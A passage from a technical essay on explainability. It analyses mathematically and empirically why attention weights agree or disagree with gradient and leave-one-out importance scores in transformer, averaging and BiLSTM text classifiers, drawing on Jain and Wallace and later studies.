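$$\log(\alpha_t c_t) = a_t + \log c_t - \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every token in the text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Kendall's $\tau$ doesn't change under strictly increasing transformations, as *High-Dimensional Gaussian Copula Regression* (2015) points out, and the logarithm is such a transformation. So the $\tau$ between attention and the score is the $\tau$ between $a_t$ and $a_t + \log c_t$. It depends on how widely the attention logits spread compared with $\log c_t$.

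Some assumptions turn this into numbers. Suppose $a_t$ and $\log c_t$ are independent and normally distributed across tokens, with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$. Then the correlation between the two logarithms is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2}} = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2}}.$$

For normal variables, $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. The same formula holds for a wider family of distributions, the elliptical ones, according to *Comparison of correlation-based measures of concordance in terms of asymptotic variance* (2020). *Generation and Simulation of Synthetic Datasets with Copulas* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for Spearman's correlation, $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$. The results are:

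| $\sigma_c / \sigma_a$ | Correlation of logarithms | Kendall's $\tau$ | Spearman's correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 65% |

These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on any classifier. Even when the other factor varies as much as the attention logits, three quarters of the pairs keep their order because both scores contain $\alpha_t$. A $\tau$ of 0.5 is therefore no evidence that $c_t$ is related to attention.

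There is some support for treating the logits as normal. Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva (2023), in *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration*, prove that if the queries and keys are normally distributed with moderate variances, the attention weights in a long text are approximately log-normal, so their logarithms are approximately normal. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) compares a Llama language model's logits on one 454-token Wikipedia passage with a normal distribution. The comparison pools all the heads in a layer and leaves out the first token, an outlier that attracts a lot of attention.

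That comes from a generative model and a single text, so it is weak evidence about one head in a small classifier. The assumption about $c_t$ has even weaker support. It can't be exactly true if $c_t$ is a norm, because $\log c_t$ then usually has a lower limit, and a normally distributed variable has none.

Under the same assumptions, Kendall's $\tau$ depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations, but Pearson's correlation between the scores themselves also depends on how large the standard deviations are. When $\sigma_a = \sigma_c$, Pearson's correlation is 0.69 if both are 0.3, 0.52 if both are 1, and 0.13 if both are 2. Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.5 in all three cases.

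### Near-uniform attention

If a head gives all tokens nearly the same weight, $\sigma_a$ is close to zero. Even modest variation in $c_t$ then determines the gradient ranking, and $\tau$ falls towards zero. The attention ranking depends on differences as small as 0.0101 against 0.0099. A low $\tau$ in this case doesn't mean that the wrong words got high attention weights, because no word got much more weight than the others.

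Nahshan and colleagues describe the spread of the logits with a temperature, which is $1/\sigma_a$ in the notation used here. They prove that the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly the weights spread over the tokens, rises with the temperature. When they trained a small RoBERTa model with one head per layer, the entropy stayed high in the first layers and fell to about zero in the middle layers. Heads can therefore end up at either extreme, so one can't assume a typical $\sigma_a$.

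At the other extreme, a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens. The logits then differ so much that $c_t$ can rarely reverse the order of two tokens, so $\tau$ is high, though much of that agreement can come from the order of tokens to which the head gives little weight.

### When attention and the other factor depend on each other

The illustration assumed that $a_t$ and $\log c_t$ are independent. If their correlation is $\kappa$, the correlation between attention and the score, both in logarithms, becomes

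$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a + \kappa\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 2\kappa\sigma_a\sigma_c}}.$$

With equal spreads, $\tau$ rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if $\kappa = 0.5$ and drops to 0.33 if $\kappa = -0.5$. The correlation is negative only if $\kappa\sigma_c < -\sigma_a$, which requires $c_t$ to spread more widely than attention. With $\sigma_c = 2\sigma_a$ and $\kappa = -0.5$, $\tau$ is zero even though the score contains $\alpha_t$.

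Training can create either kind of dependence, because it shapes the logits and the readouts together. But one negative dependence is there from the start. Let $f_{-t}$ be the attention-weighted average readout of all the other tokens. Then

$$f_t - f = (1 - \alpha_t)(f_t - f_{-t}).$$

A token with 90% of the attention largely determines the output, so its readout must be close to $f$. Only a tenth of the difference between its readout and those of the other tokens remains in $g_t$. When attention is spread over many tokens, this effect is negligible.

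Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured a comparable pair of factors in BERT. An attention head multiplies each vector by an attention weight and adds up the results, and they measured the length of each vector before this multiplication. They used 992 Wikipedia sequences and the pretrained BERT-base model, before any training as a classifier. The standard deviation of the length was 22% of its mean on average over the heads, and 12% in the most uniform head. If the logits had a standard deviation of 1, the average variation of 22% would give a $\tau$ of roughly 0.86 between attention and the weighted length.

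That is probably too optimistic for a gradient score, because two vectors of the same length can point in opposite directions and have opposite readouts. A readout can therefore vary much more than a length.

Their correlations between the attention weight and the length depend strongly on the type of token:

| Type of token | Spearman's correlation between attention weight and vector length |
|---|---|
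| [SEP], which marks the end of a passage | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For ordinary words, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that attention weight and vector length are independent. For special tokens, the two partly cancel, because a head that gives [SEP] a large weight tends to have a short vector for it, so little information from the token gets through. (Each correlation pools cases from all the texts, layers and heads, so it isn't a correlation between the words of one text.) Including special tokens and punctuation in the ranking could therefore change the measured agreement a good deal.

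Vector length is also related to word frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and found a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, not by giving them less attention. If a classifier keeps this pattern, its attention weights will overrate common words compared with any score that includes the vectors.

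### Why norms should agree better than gradient times embedding

The variation in $c_t$ depends on which gradient score one picks. For the L2 norm, $c_t$ is the length of $u + (f_t - f)\,r$. Changing $f_t$ moves this vector along the direction of $r$ and leaves the part of $u$ that is perpendicular to $r$ untouched. Calling that part $u_\perp$,

$$c_t = \|u + (f_t - f)\, r\|_2 \;\ge\; \|u_\perp\|_2.$$

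A token's factor can't fall below this floor, however unremarkable its readout is. If $u$ and $r$ are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular in 128 dimensions, so the floor is almost the full length of $u$. This floor also applies to the L1 norm, which is never smaller than the L2 norm.

The factor for gradient times embedding is $f_t + a_t(f_t - f)$, or $f_t$ if one holds the attention weights fixed, and either can be zero or negative. In the five-token example, the norm factors range from 1.0 to 2.7. The absolute values of the factors for the full gradient times embedding range from 0 to 5.9, and the value for "neat" is more than ten times the value for "plot". No plausible difference in attention between those two words would guarantee that attention and gradient times embedding rank them in the same order.

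The floor can have a large effect on $\tau$. Suppose the logits and readouts are independent standard normal variables, $u$ and $r$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the text is long enough that $f$ is about zero. Then the logarithm of the norm factor has a standard deviation of about 0.26, and $\tau$ between attention and the L2 norm is about 0.84. The logarithm of $|f_t|$ has a standard deviation of about 1.11, and $\tau$ between attention and $\alpha_t|f_t|$ is about 0.51.

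In this classifier, Jain and Wallace's procedure gives the score $\alpha_t|f_t|$. A low correlation is therefore more likely with this score than with a norm of the full gradient.

The advantage of the norms isn't guaranteed. If the readouts vary widely and $r$ is long compared with $u$, the norm factor is approximately $|f_t - f|$ times a constant. The floor then has little effect, and the standard deviation of $\log c_t$ also approaches 1.11. The same happens if $u$ and $r$ point in almost the same direction, because $u_\perp$ is then small.

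### What happens when the score keeps its sign

The scores so far were all positive or absolute values. A signed score can disagree with attention even if the two agree perfectly about which words have a large effect, because more attention tends to mean a higher score when a token's factor is positive and a lower score when it is negative.

Suppose a share $p$ of the tokens have a positive factor, and the sign is unrelated to both the attention weight and the size of the score. Let $\tau_{\text{abs}}$ be Kendall's $\tau$ between attention and the absolute score. Pairs of two positive tokens make up $p^2$ of all pairs and contribute $p^2\tau_{\text{abs}}$. Pairs of two negative tokens contribute $-(1-p)^2\tau_{\text{abs}}$. In a mixed pair the positive token always has the higher score, but it has more attention only half the time, so these pairs cancel out. The total is

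$$\tau_{\text{signed}} = \big[p^2 - (1-p)^2\big]\,\tau_{\text{abs}} = (2p - 1)\,\tau_{\text{abs}}.$$

The signed correlation is zero when there are equally many positive and negative tokens, no matter how well the sizes agree. It is half the unsigned correlation when three quarters of the tokens are positive, and it is negative when fewer than half are.

This also makes averages over a dataset hard to interpret. In negative reviews, most of the influential words may push $f$ down, which would give negative correlations that offset the positive ones from positive reviews. Measuring the effect on the predicted class instead of on $f$ would avoid part of this problem.

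Lopardo and colleagues have one example of the effect, though it involves LIME and not a gradient. For the one-layer model, they show that a word's LIME coefficient in a long text is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\big(\alpha_t f_t - \alpha_{h,t} f_{h,t}\big),$$

written here for one head and a word that occurs once. The second product is what the placeholder that LIME substitutes for a removed word would contribute at the same position. The first product is again the attention weight times the readout, so LIME shares the factor $\alpha_t$ too.

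They then trained a classifier with six layers of six heads and compared LIME scores with the average first-layer attention for a single negative review. Pearson's correlation was −0.42 with signed LIME scores and 0.67 with their absolute values. This shows how much the sign alone can change the result, but one review can't establish how strong the relation is in general.

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) try to give attention a sign in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* by including a version that skips the softmax and uses the raw logits, which can be negative. For a single head, this doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a text, because the softmax preserves order. A negative logit means that the key vector points away from the query vector, so the token tends to get little attention. It doesn't show whether the token pushes the output up or down, which depends on the token's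 readout.

### Several heads

With $K$ heads, the gradient is an average of $K$ vectors, each with its own attention weight:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_t^{(i)} g_t^{(i)}.$$

With several heads, the gradient no longer has a common factor to pull out unless the heads share the same $g_t$. If they do, the gradient is the average attention times $g_t$, and everything said about one head carries over. Otherwise, the heads' contributions can reinforce or cancel one another before the norm is taken, so the norm of their sum need not equal the sum of their norms.

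Take two heads with opposite vectors, $u$ and $-u$. Token A gets a weight of 0.5 from both. Its value route is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5u - 0.5u) = 0$, while its average attention is 0.5. Token B gets 0.3 from the first head and 0.05 from the second. Its average attention is only 0.175, but its value route is $0.125u$. Attention ranks A far above B, and the value route ranks B above A. (The attention route may leave A with some gradient, because the heads usually have different vectors $r$.)

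The relation between average attention and the norm is therefore lopsided. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\nabla_{e_t} f\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \alpha_t^{(i)} \big\|g_t^{(i)}\big\| \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \alpha_t^{(i)}\Big)\, \max_i \big\|g_t^{(i)}\big\|.$$

A word with very little average attention can't have a large gradient unless one of its vectors $g_t^{(i)}$ is unusually long, but a word with a lot of average attention can still have a small or even zero gradient. This doesn't apply to [CLS], because its embedding also changes the queries.

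Cancellation affects both the L1 and L2 norms, because each is computed after the heads' contributions are summed. Of the gradient scores that Lopardo and colleagues link to attention, only the mean of the gradient's coordinates is a weighted sum of the heads' attention weights. But its coefficients differ between heads and tokens and can be negative.

Nor is the average always a better match than the maximum. Suppose a classifier has six heads whose vectors $g_t^{(i)}$ all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. Pythagoras' theorem then makes the L2 norm proportional to

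$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \big(\alpha_t^{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

Squaring favours tokens that receive a large weight from one head. Compare a token that gets 0.55 from one head and 0.01 from the other five with a token that gets 0.15 from all six:

| | Average attention | Maximum attention | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 from one head, 0.01 from five | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.15 from all six heads | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

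The first token has the higher maximum attention and L2 norm, while the second has the higher average attention. This contradicts the idea that maximum attention and the L2 norm generally don't correlate. If the heads' vectors were identical instead of perpendicular, the average would match the norm exactly and the maximum wouldn't.

Taking the maximum or the average over heads ignores how strongly each head affects the output. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one word but has a very short $u$, that word gets a high maximum and a fairly high average even though the head barely affects the output. Conversely, a head with near-uniform attention adds almost the same amount to every word's average, so it hardly changes the attention ranking, but its vectors $g_t^{(i)}$ can still differ between words and change the gradient ranking.

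Mylonas and colleagues note that summing over heads ranks tokens exactly as averaging does. They also consider multiplying the heads' attention matrices and selecting a single head, because different heads learn different relationships between tokens. Combining these options with similar choices for the layers and for how to read scores off the final matrix gives 784 candidate explanations per text for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Their method picks one for each text by testing how the prediction changes when it removes tokens.

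Selecting one head removes the averaging from the attention scores, but the gradient of $f$ still mixes all the heads. In a one-layer classifier, one can also differentiate the selected head's own output $f_i$. Its gradient is $\alpha_t^{(i)} g_t^{(i)}$, so the two scores again share the factor $\alpha_t^{(i)}$. This head-by-head comparison avoids cancellation, but it doesn't give one score per word for the whole prediction.

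Kobayashi and colleagues do the opposite when they analyse a whole layer. They multiply each head's vector for a token by its attention weight, add the results across heads, and then measure the length of the sum. If the vectors from two heads cancel, the token's score falls, as it should for a measure of what the token contributes to the layer's output. An average of the attention weights doesn't reflect this because it leaves out the vectors.

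## Why agreement falls when the encoder mixes words

In the one-layer classifier, each value vector comes from a single word, so within a head the attention weight on a word multiplies that word's whole gradient. A recurrent encoder passes information between words before the attention layer averages the vectors. The weight at a position then applies to a vector that may depend on many words, while the gradient score is still for one word. Jain and Wallace measured the effect of this mixing by training classifiers with and without it.

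### The 2019 experiment

"Attention is not Explanation" used seven datasets with two classes each. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB of whole reviews. Another dataset contains tweets that may report a bad reaction to a drug, one contains newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, and one contains news articles about business or world affairs. The last two consist of hospital discharge summaries. The classifier has to recognise diabetes in one and tell chronic from acute anemia in the other.

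For each dataset, they trained one classifier with a BiLSTM and one with the averaging encoder. Both used additive attention, with logits from a small tanh network. Scaled dot-product attention gave broadly similar results. The table gives the mean Kendall's $\tau$ between attention and each of their two scores: absolute gradient times embedding, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and leave-one-out. Values for class 0 come before the slash and those for class 1 after it.

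| Dataset | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM, gradient | Averaging encoder, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
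| Diabetes notes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anemia notes | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

In every row, the $\tau$ between attention and the gradient is higher with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM, by at least 0.2 for each class. On IMDB, attention and the gradient put about 83% of word pairs in the same order with the averaging encoder and about 69% with the BiLSTM.

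Poor classification doesn't explain the averaging encoder's higher agreement. Jain and Wallace report comparable performance for the two encoders on these classification tasks. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) trained a similar pair, which differed by only about one percentage point on IMDB (89.5% against 88.3%) but by about seven on the diabetes notes. Jain and Wallace found the same contrast in $\tau$ on question answering, but the averaging encoder performed markedly worse there, so weaker performance is harder to rule out as the cause.

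Later work also found low BiLSTM values, though the exact figures vary. In *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, a student project at the University of Amsterdam, Neely and Schouten (2020) rewrote the experiment from scratch and got somewhat lower means of 0.28 and 0.19 on SST and 0.24 and 0.32 on IMDB.

### Weak but significant

For the BiLSTM, Jain and Wallace also report a statistically significant correlation in 100% of the anemia notes but only 58% to 59% of the SST documents, although the mean $\tau$ is about the same. The difference comes from document length, as they point out.

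If two rankings of $n$ tokens have nothing to do with each other, $\tau$ is zero on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}.$$

When two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of $\tau$ is 0.17 for a 19-token sentence, so $\tau$ has to reach about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level. For a note of 2,188 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.014, and a $\tau$ of 0.03 is enough. A significant result on a long document therefore only rules out that the two rankings are unrelated. In the anemia notes, the BiLSTM's attention and gradient rankings still disagree on the order of more than a quarter of all token pairs.

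### Do the other scores agree with each other?

A low $\tau$ could also mean that the gradient scores are unreliable. Jain and Wallace checked this by comparing gradients with leave-one-out scores in the BiLSTM models. On average, the $\tau$ between these two was about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients, and more than 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out. The only exception in the second comparison was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compared attention in a BiLSTM with several attribution methods. Attention again agreed weakly with all of them, while some of them agreed strongly with each other, especially when the input was a single text.

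The agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores is reassuring, but the two aren't independent. Gradient times embedding approximates the effect of deleting a token, which leave-one-out measures directly, so they ought to agree. Their agreement shows that gradient scores contain more than noise, but not that they are the right standard for judging attention.

### One position or all of them

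The averaging encoder has a simple formula for Jain and Wallace's score. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the final layer, so that the token readout is $f_t = \theta \cdot h_t$. Without biases, the encoder computes $h_t = \text{ReLU}(We_t)$. Take one coordinate of this vector and call the corresponding row of the matrix $w$. If $w \cdot e_t$ is positive, the ReLU leaves it alone, the derivative with respect to $e_t$ is $w$, and the dot product of that derivative with $e_t$ gives back $w \cdot e_t$. If $w \cdot e_t$ is negative, the coordinate and its derivative are both zero. So multiplying the derivative of $h_t$ by the embedding returns exactly $h_t$, and the score is

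$$g_t = C\,\alpha_t\,|\theta \cdot h_t|.$$

The constant $C$ is the slope of the sigmoid, which is the same for every word in the text. The score is therefore the attention weight times the size of the readout, as in the one-layer transformer classifier.

Under the normal distributions in the earlier illustration, if attention and readouts were independent, the measured $\tau$ of 0.65 to 0.81 would mean that $\log|f_t|$ varies 0.3 to 0.6 times as much as the attention logits. It could vary more if training gives words with large readouts more attention. The correlations alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

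In a BiLSTM, changing one word can change the vectors at all positions. With the attention weights fixed, the score becomes

$$g_t = C\,\Big|\sum_s \alpha_s\, m_{st}\Big|, \qquad m_{st} = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t}(\theta \cdot h_s).$$

Here $m_{st}$ is the part of the readout at position $s$ that a linear approximation assigns to word $t$. In the averaging encoder, $m_{st}$ is zero unless $s = t$, so only the term with $\alpha_t$ remains. In a BiLSTM, $\alpha_t$ appears in one of many terms.

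Take the two-word text "was superb", with an attention weight of 0.8 on "was" and 0.2 on "superb". Suppose the vector at "was" is 30% "was" and 70% "superb", because the right-to-left pass has already read "superb" when it gets there. The vector at "superb" is all "superb". If both words affect the output equally strongly per unit, their contributions are

$$0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.76.$$

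An attention heatmap would highlight "was", but three quarters of the output comes from "superb", so ranking the words by their contribution to the output reverses their order. "Was" would have to contribute more than 62.5% of the encoder's vector at its own position to still rank first.

Mixing doesn't always reverse rankings. Suppose each vector in a text of $n$ words keeps a share $\lambda$ of its own word and draws the rest equally from all $n$ words. If word $t$ affects the output with strength $c_t$, its score is proportional to

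$$c_t\Big[\lambda \alpha_t + \frac{1-\lambda}{n}\Big].$$

When all words have the same strength, the score ranks them exactly as attention does. But real words differ in strength, and mixing shrinks the advantage that a high attention weight gives. Suppose two words in a 100-word text have attention weights of 0.10 and 0.01, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The bracketed terms are 0.019 and 0.010, so a tenfold difference in attention becomes a factor of 1.9. The second word gets the higher score if it is twice as strong as the first. Without mixing, it would need to be more than ten times as strong. If $\lambda$ is zero, the attention weights do not affect the score.

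### Evidence that mixing is the cause

Jain and Wallace offer mixing as a hypothesis, but their comparison of two encoders can't confirm it on its own, because a BiLSTM differs from an averaging encoder in other ways. Its gates and tanh functions mean that gradient times embedding wouldn't equal a word's full contribution even in a one-word text.

A more direct test keeps the model the same and compares attention with two sets of importance scores, one for the words and one for the vectors that the encoder makes from them. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, did this for BiLSTM classifiers on three of the same datasets, using the L2 norm of the gradient and a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that allows for ties:

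| Dataset | Attention and encoder vectors | Attention and input words |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| SST | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Most of the agreement disappears between the encoder's output and its input. The gradient with respect to $h_t$ contains the factor $\alpha_t$ by construction, so a high value in the first column is not independent proof that attention picks out the right vectors. The encoder dilutes this factor when it mixes words, and the second column shows how much agreement remains. It also shows that using a norm instead of gradient times embedding doesn't restore the agreement.

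Meister and colleagues then replaced the softmax with sparsemax, a function that can give a position a weight of exactly zero. Attention's agreement with the gradient scores rose to about 0.98 for the encoder vectors but stayed between 0.25 and 0.45 for the words. Attention can therefore rank the encoder vectors almost perfectly by importance and still be unreliable for judging which words matter.

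They also measured how widely the influence on each vector is spread across words. For each vector, they calculated the entropy of the words' shares of the total influence, scaled so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. The BiLSTM averages were 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. For texts of average length, the IMDB figure corresponds to about 40 of 179 words sharing the influence equally, and the SST figure to about 15 of 19.

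In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained classifiers on reviews and Yahoo Answers questions with a recurrent encoder (which can spread information across the whole text), a convolutional encoder (which reaches only two words to either side), or no encoder. They then removed vectors from the average, starting with the highest attention weight and rescaling the remaining weights each time, until the predicted class changed.

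With recurrent encoders, changing the prediction often required removing a very large fraction of the vectors, even in texts of hundreds of words. The prediction changed much sooner with the convolutional encoder and sooner still with no encoder. This would be expected if a recurrent encoder copies the decisive information into many vectors, because the remaining vectors still hold it after the first ones are removed. Without an encoder, removing vectors in order of attention weight changed the prediction about as soon as removing them in order of the gradient with respect to the attention weights, or sooner. With an encoder, the gradient ranking usually changed the prediction sooner.

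Removing vectors in random order also changed the prediction sooner in models without an encoder. Serrano and Smith take this as a sign that these models make more brittle decisions. Some of the difference may therefore come from this brittleness rather than from where the information is located.

Mohankumar and colleagues' results also fit the mixing account. In their LSTM classifiers, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, though it made up about 11% of the tokens. A full stop has little meaning on its own, but its vector can summarise the sentence before it. They also found that the vectors within a text point in similar directions. The average cosine between a vector and the mean vector was between 0.46 and 0.77 on the classification datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.25 for random directions.

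Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the vectors summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words. However, similarity is a poor predictor of how far agreement falls. It was 0.77 on both 20 Newsgroups and the drug reaction tweets, but Jain and Wallace's mean $\tau$ was about 0.1 on the first and 0.45 on the second. (They used different models, so one shouldn't make too much of this.)

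Training a classifier does not require the vector at each position to represent the word there. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) identifies the lack of such a word-level objective as the likely reason the vectors are only weakly linked to their words, and proposes changes to the model and its training to strengthen that link.

### What the fixed attention weights leave out

Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed to match the heatmap. In the averaging encoder, this leaves out only the effect of a word on its own logit. In a BiLSTM it leaves out more, because a word can change the vector at every position and therefore every logit. The full gradient times embedding, before the sigmoid, is

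$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \sum_s \alpha_s \big[\, m_{st} + (f_s - f)\, n_{st} \,\big], \qquad n_{st} = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} a_s.$$

The second term covers cases such as a "but" that makes the encoder change the vectors of later words so that they receive more attention. Such a word can strongly affect the classifier's output even when its own attention weight and fixed-attention score are both small.

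The leave-one-out results suggest that this omission does not cause the low correlations. Deleting a word and rerunning the classifier lets all the attention weights change, yet for the BiLSTM the leave-one-out $\tau$ is never more than 0.01 above the gradient $\tau$ in any class, and it is often lower.

### Clinical notes

Heatmaps are especially tempting in medicine, where a doctor may want to see which part of a long record led to a warning. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the experiment on hospital records that averaged between 2,586 and 3,901 tokens per patient. Three tasks used intensive care records to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The other two concerned complications after hip or knee surgery.

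| Task | BiLSTM | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Death within a year | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| 25 conditions | 0.24 | 0.89 |

All of these correlations were significant in every document, as expected at this length. The last task has the largest gap between encoders. Attention and gradients rank the tokens almost identically with the averaging encoder, while the BiLSTM has one of the lowest correlations.

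Adding attention to the LSTM raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes, by 8 to 13 points depending on the task. The low $\tau$ is therefore unlikely to result from an attention layer that contributes nothing to the predictions and so could have arbitrary weights. But the exact weights seem to matter less than having a weighted average at all. The model performed about as well when Jain and colleagues trained it with fixed weights derived from a simple logistic regression, although these weights could differ considerably from the learned ones.

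### A few decisive words

In their 2019 experiment, Jain and Wallace report better agreement between attention and the other scores when a few words reliably indicate the positive class, as in the diabetes notes and the drug reaction tweets.

The class means only partly support this. The leave-one-out $\tau$ is higher for tweets that report a drug reaction (0.40) than for other tweets (0.29), but the gradient $\tau$ is 0.45 for both. For the diabetes notes, the gradient $\tau$ is lower for the positive class (0.38) than for the negative class (0.47).

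Kendall's $\tau$ is poor at detecting this effect in long texts. If a diabetes note of 1,858 tokens contains five decisive words, only about 0.5% of all pairs include at least one of them, so moving all five from the middle of the attention ranking to the top can hardly change $\tau$. In a 20-word tweet, a single decisive word is part of 10% of the pairs. Attention may therefore rank the decisive words highly in the diabetes notes without visibly affecting the mean $\tau$. Jain and Wallace's separate test is some evidence for this, since shuffling the attention weights changed positive diabetes predictions a lot.

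The same arithmetic applies to the surgery records, where the BiLSTM's $\tau$ is about 0.1 higher for patients with complications. A handful of words can't produce a difference that large in notes of about 2,600 tokens, so attention and gradient must agree better over a large part of the ranking, for reasons the study doesn't investigate.

### Irrelevant words

The main objection to the experiment is that Kendall's $\tau$ counts the many words with almost no effect on the label, so it could be low even though attention and the gradient agree on the words that matter. For instance, suppose a text has ten words, and both scores put the same word far ahead but order the other nine independently. The scores agree on the 9 pairs that include the top word, and the other 36 pairs cancel out on average, so $\tau$ is about 9/45, or 0.2.

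Jain and Wallace give two reasons why this kind of noise can't fully explain the low agreement. It should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, but that correlation is much higher. It should affect the averaging encoder too, but there the $\tau$ between attention and leave-one-out is on average about 0.375 higher than in the BiLSTM.

Both replies are weaker than they look. Gradients and leave-one-out both estimate how much each word affects the output, so they can agree on the order of words with tiny effects while attention orders those words differently. In the averaging encoder, every word's gradient contains the factor $\alpha_t$, so the attention and gradient rankings agree on the irrelevant words too. A BiLSTM's attention could therefore still match the gradient at the top of the ranking and differ only further down. Jain and Wallace leave this possibility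 open.

Mohankumar and colleagues consider Kendall's $\tau$ misleading for this reason and use Pearson's correlation instead. For a plain LSTM, they report mean correlations of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, far above the values of $\tau$. The correlation was lower on Yelp (0.55) and Amazon reviews (0.43). However, a single dominant word can inflate Pearson's correlation.

Neely and Schouten tested the top of the ranking directly. They trained BiLSTM classifiers with sparsemax and counted the words with non-zero attention in each text. If there were $k$ of them, they compared these with the $k$ words that had the highest gradient scores, using a version of Kendall's $\tau$ for lists that need not contain the same items. (Jain and Wallace's published code already included it.) The results depend heavily on the type of attention:

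| Attention and words compared | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, all words | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Additive, top $k$ | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.83 |
| Dot-product, all words | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.44 / 0.35 |
| Dot-product, top $k$ | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.48 |

The objection looks strong for additive attention, which Jain and Wallace used for their main results, because mean agreement on the top words is two to four times as high as on all words. But the standard deviations are between 0.40 and 0.53, so a minority of texts must have values far below these means. A user who looks at one heatmap can't tell whether its text is in that minority.

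With dot-product attention, the improvement is smaller on IMDB and absent on SST. Dropping the zero-weight words barely changes the SST values, which suggests that there were few of them. If so, $k$ was close to the full sentence length, and the comparison didn't isolate the top words. Neely and Schouten also trained their models with sparse attention from the start, so their results don't directly show the top of the ranking in the original experiment's softmax models.

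## How training raises or lowers the agreement

In a one-layer classifier, attention and gradients agree better when the attention logits spread widely compared with the other factor in the gradient, and when tokens with large readouts also have large logits. Whether these conditions hold depends on the parameter values that training produces. Ordinary training tends to move the parameters toward meeting them, but the effect is often weak, and several researchers have tried to strengthen it.

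### One update for a positive review

The label $y$ is $1$ for a positive text and $-1$ for a negative one. The usual loss for two classes is $\log(1 + \exp(-yf))$, where $f$ is the model's output. Its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-y\beta$, where $\beta = 1/(1 + \exp(yf))$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

In the one-layer gradient, raising the logit $a_t$ changes the output at the rate $\alpha_t (f_t - f)$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore changes the logit by

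$$\Delta a_t = \eta\, y\, \beta\, \alpha_t (f_t - f).$$

In a positive text, training raises the attention on tokens whose readout is above the average and lowers it on the rest. In the earlier five-token example, the output is 0.44, so with a positive label and a step size of 1, $\beta$ is 0.39.

| Token | Readout $f_t$ | Weight before | Change in logit | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.080 | −0.014 | 0.080 |
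| plot | 0.2 | 0.150 | −0.014 | 0.150 |
| dull | −1 | 0.400 | −0.226 | 0.323 |
| neat | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.003 | 0.122 |
| superb | 3 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.325 |

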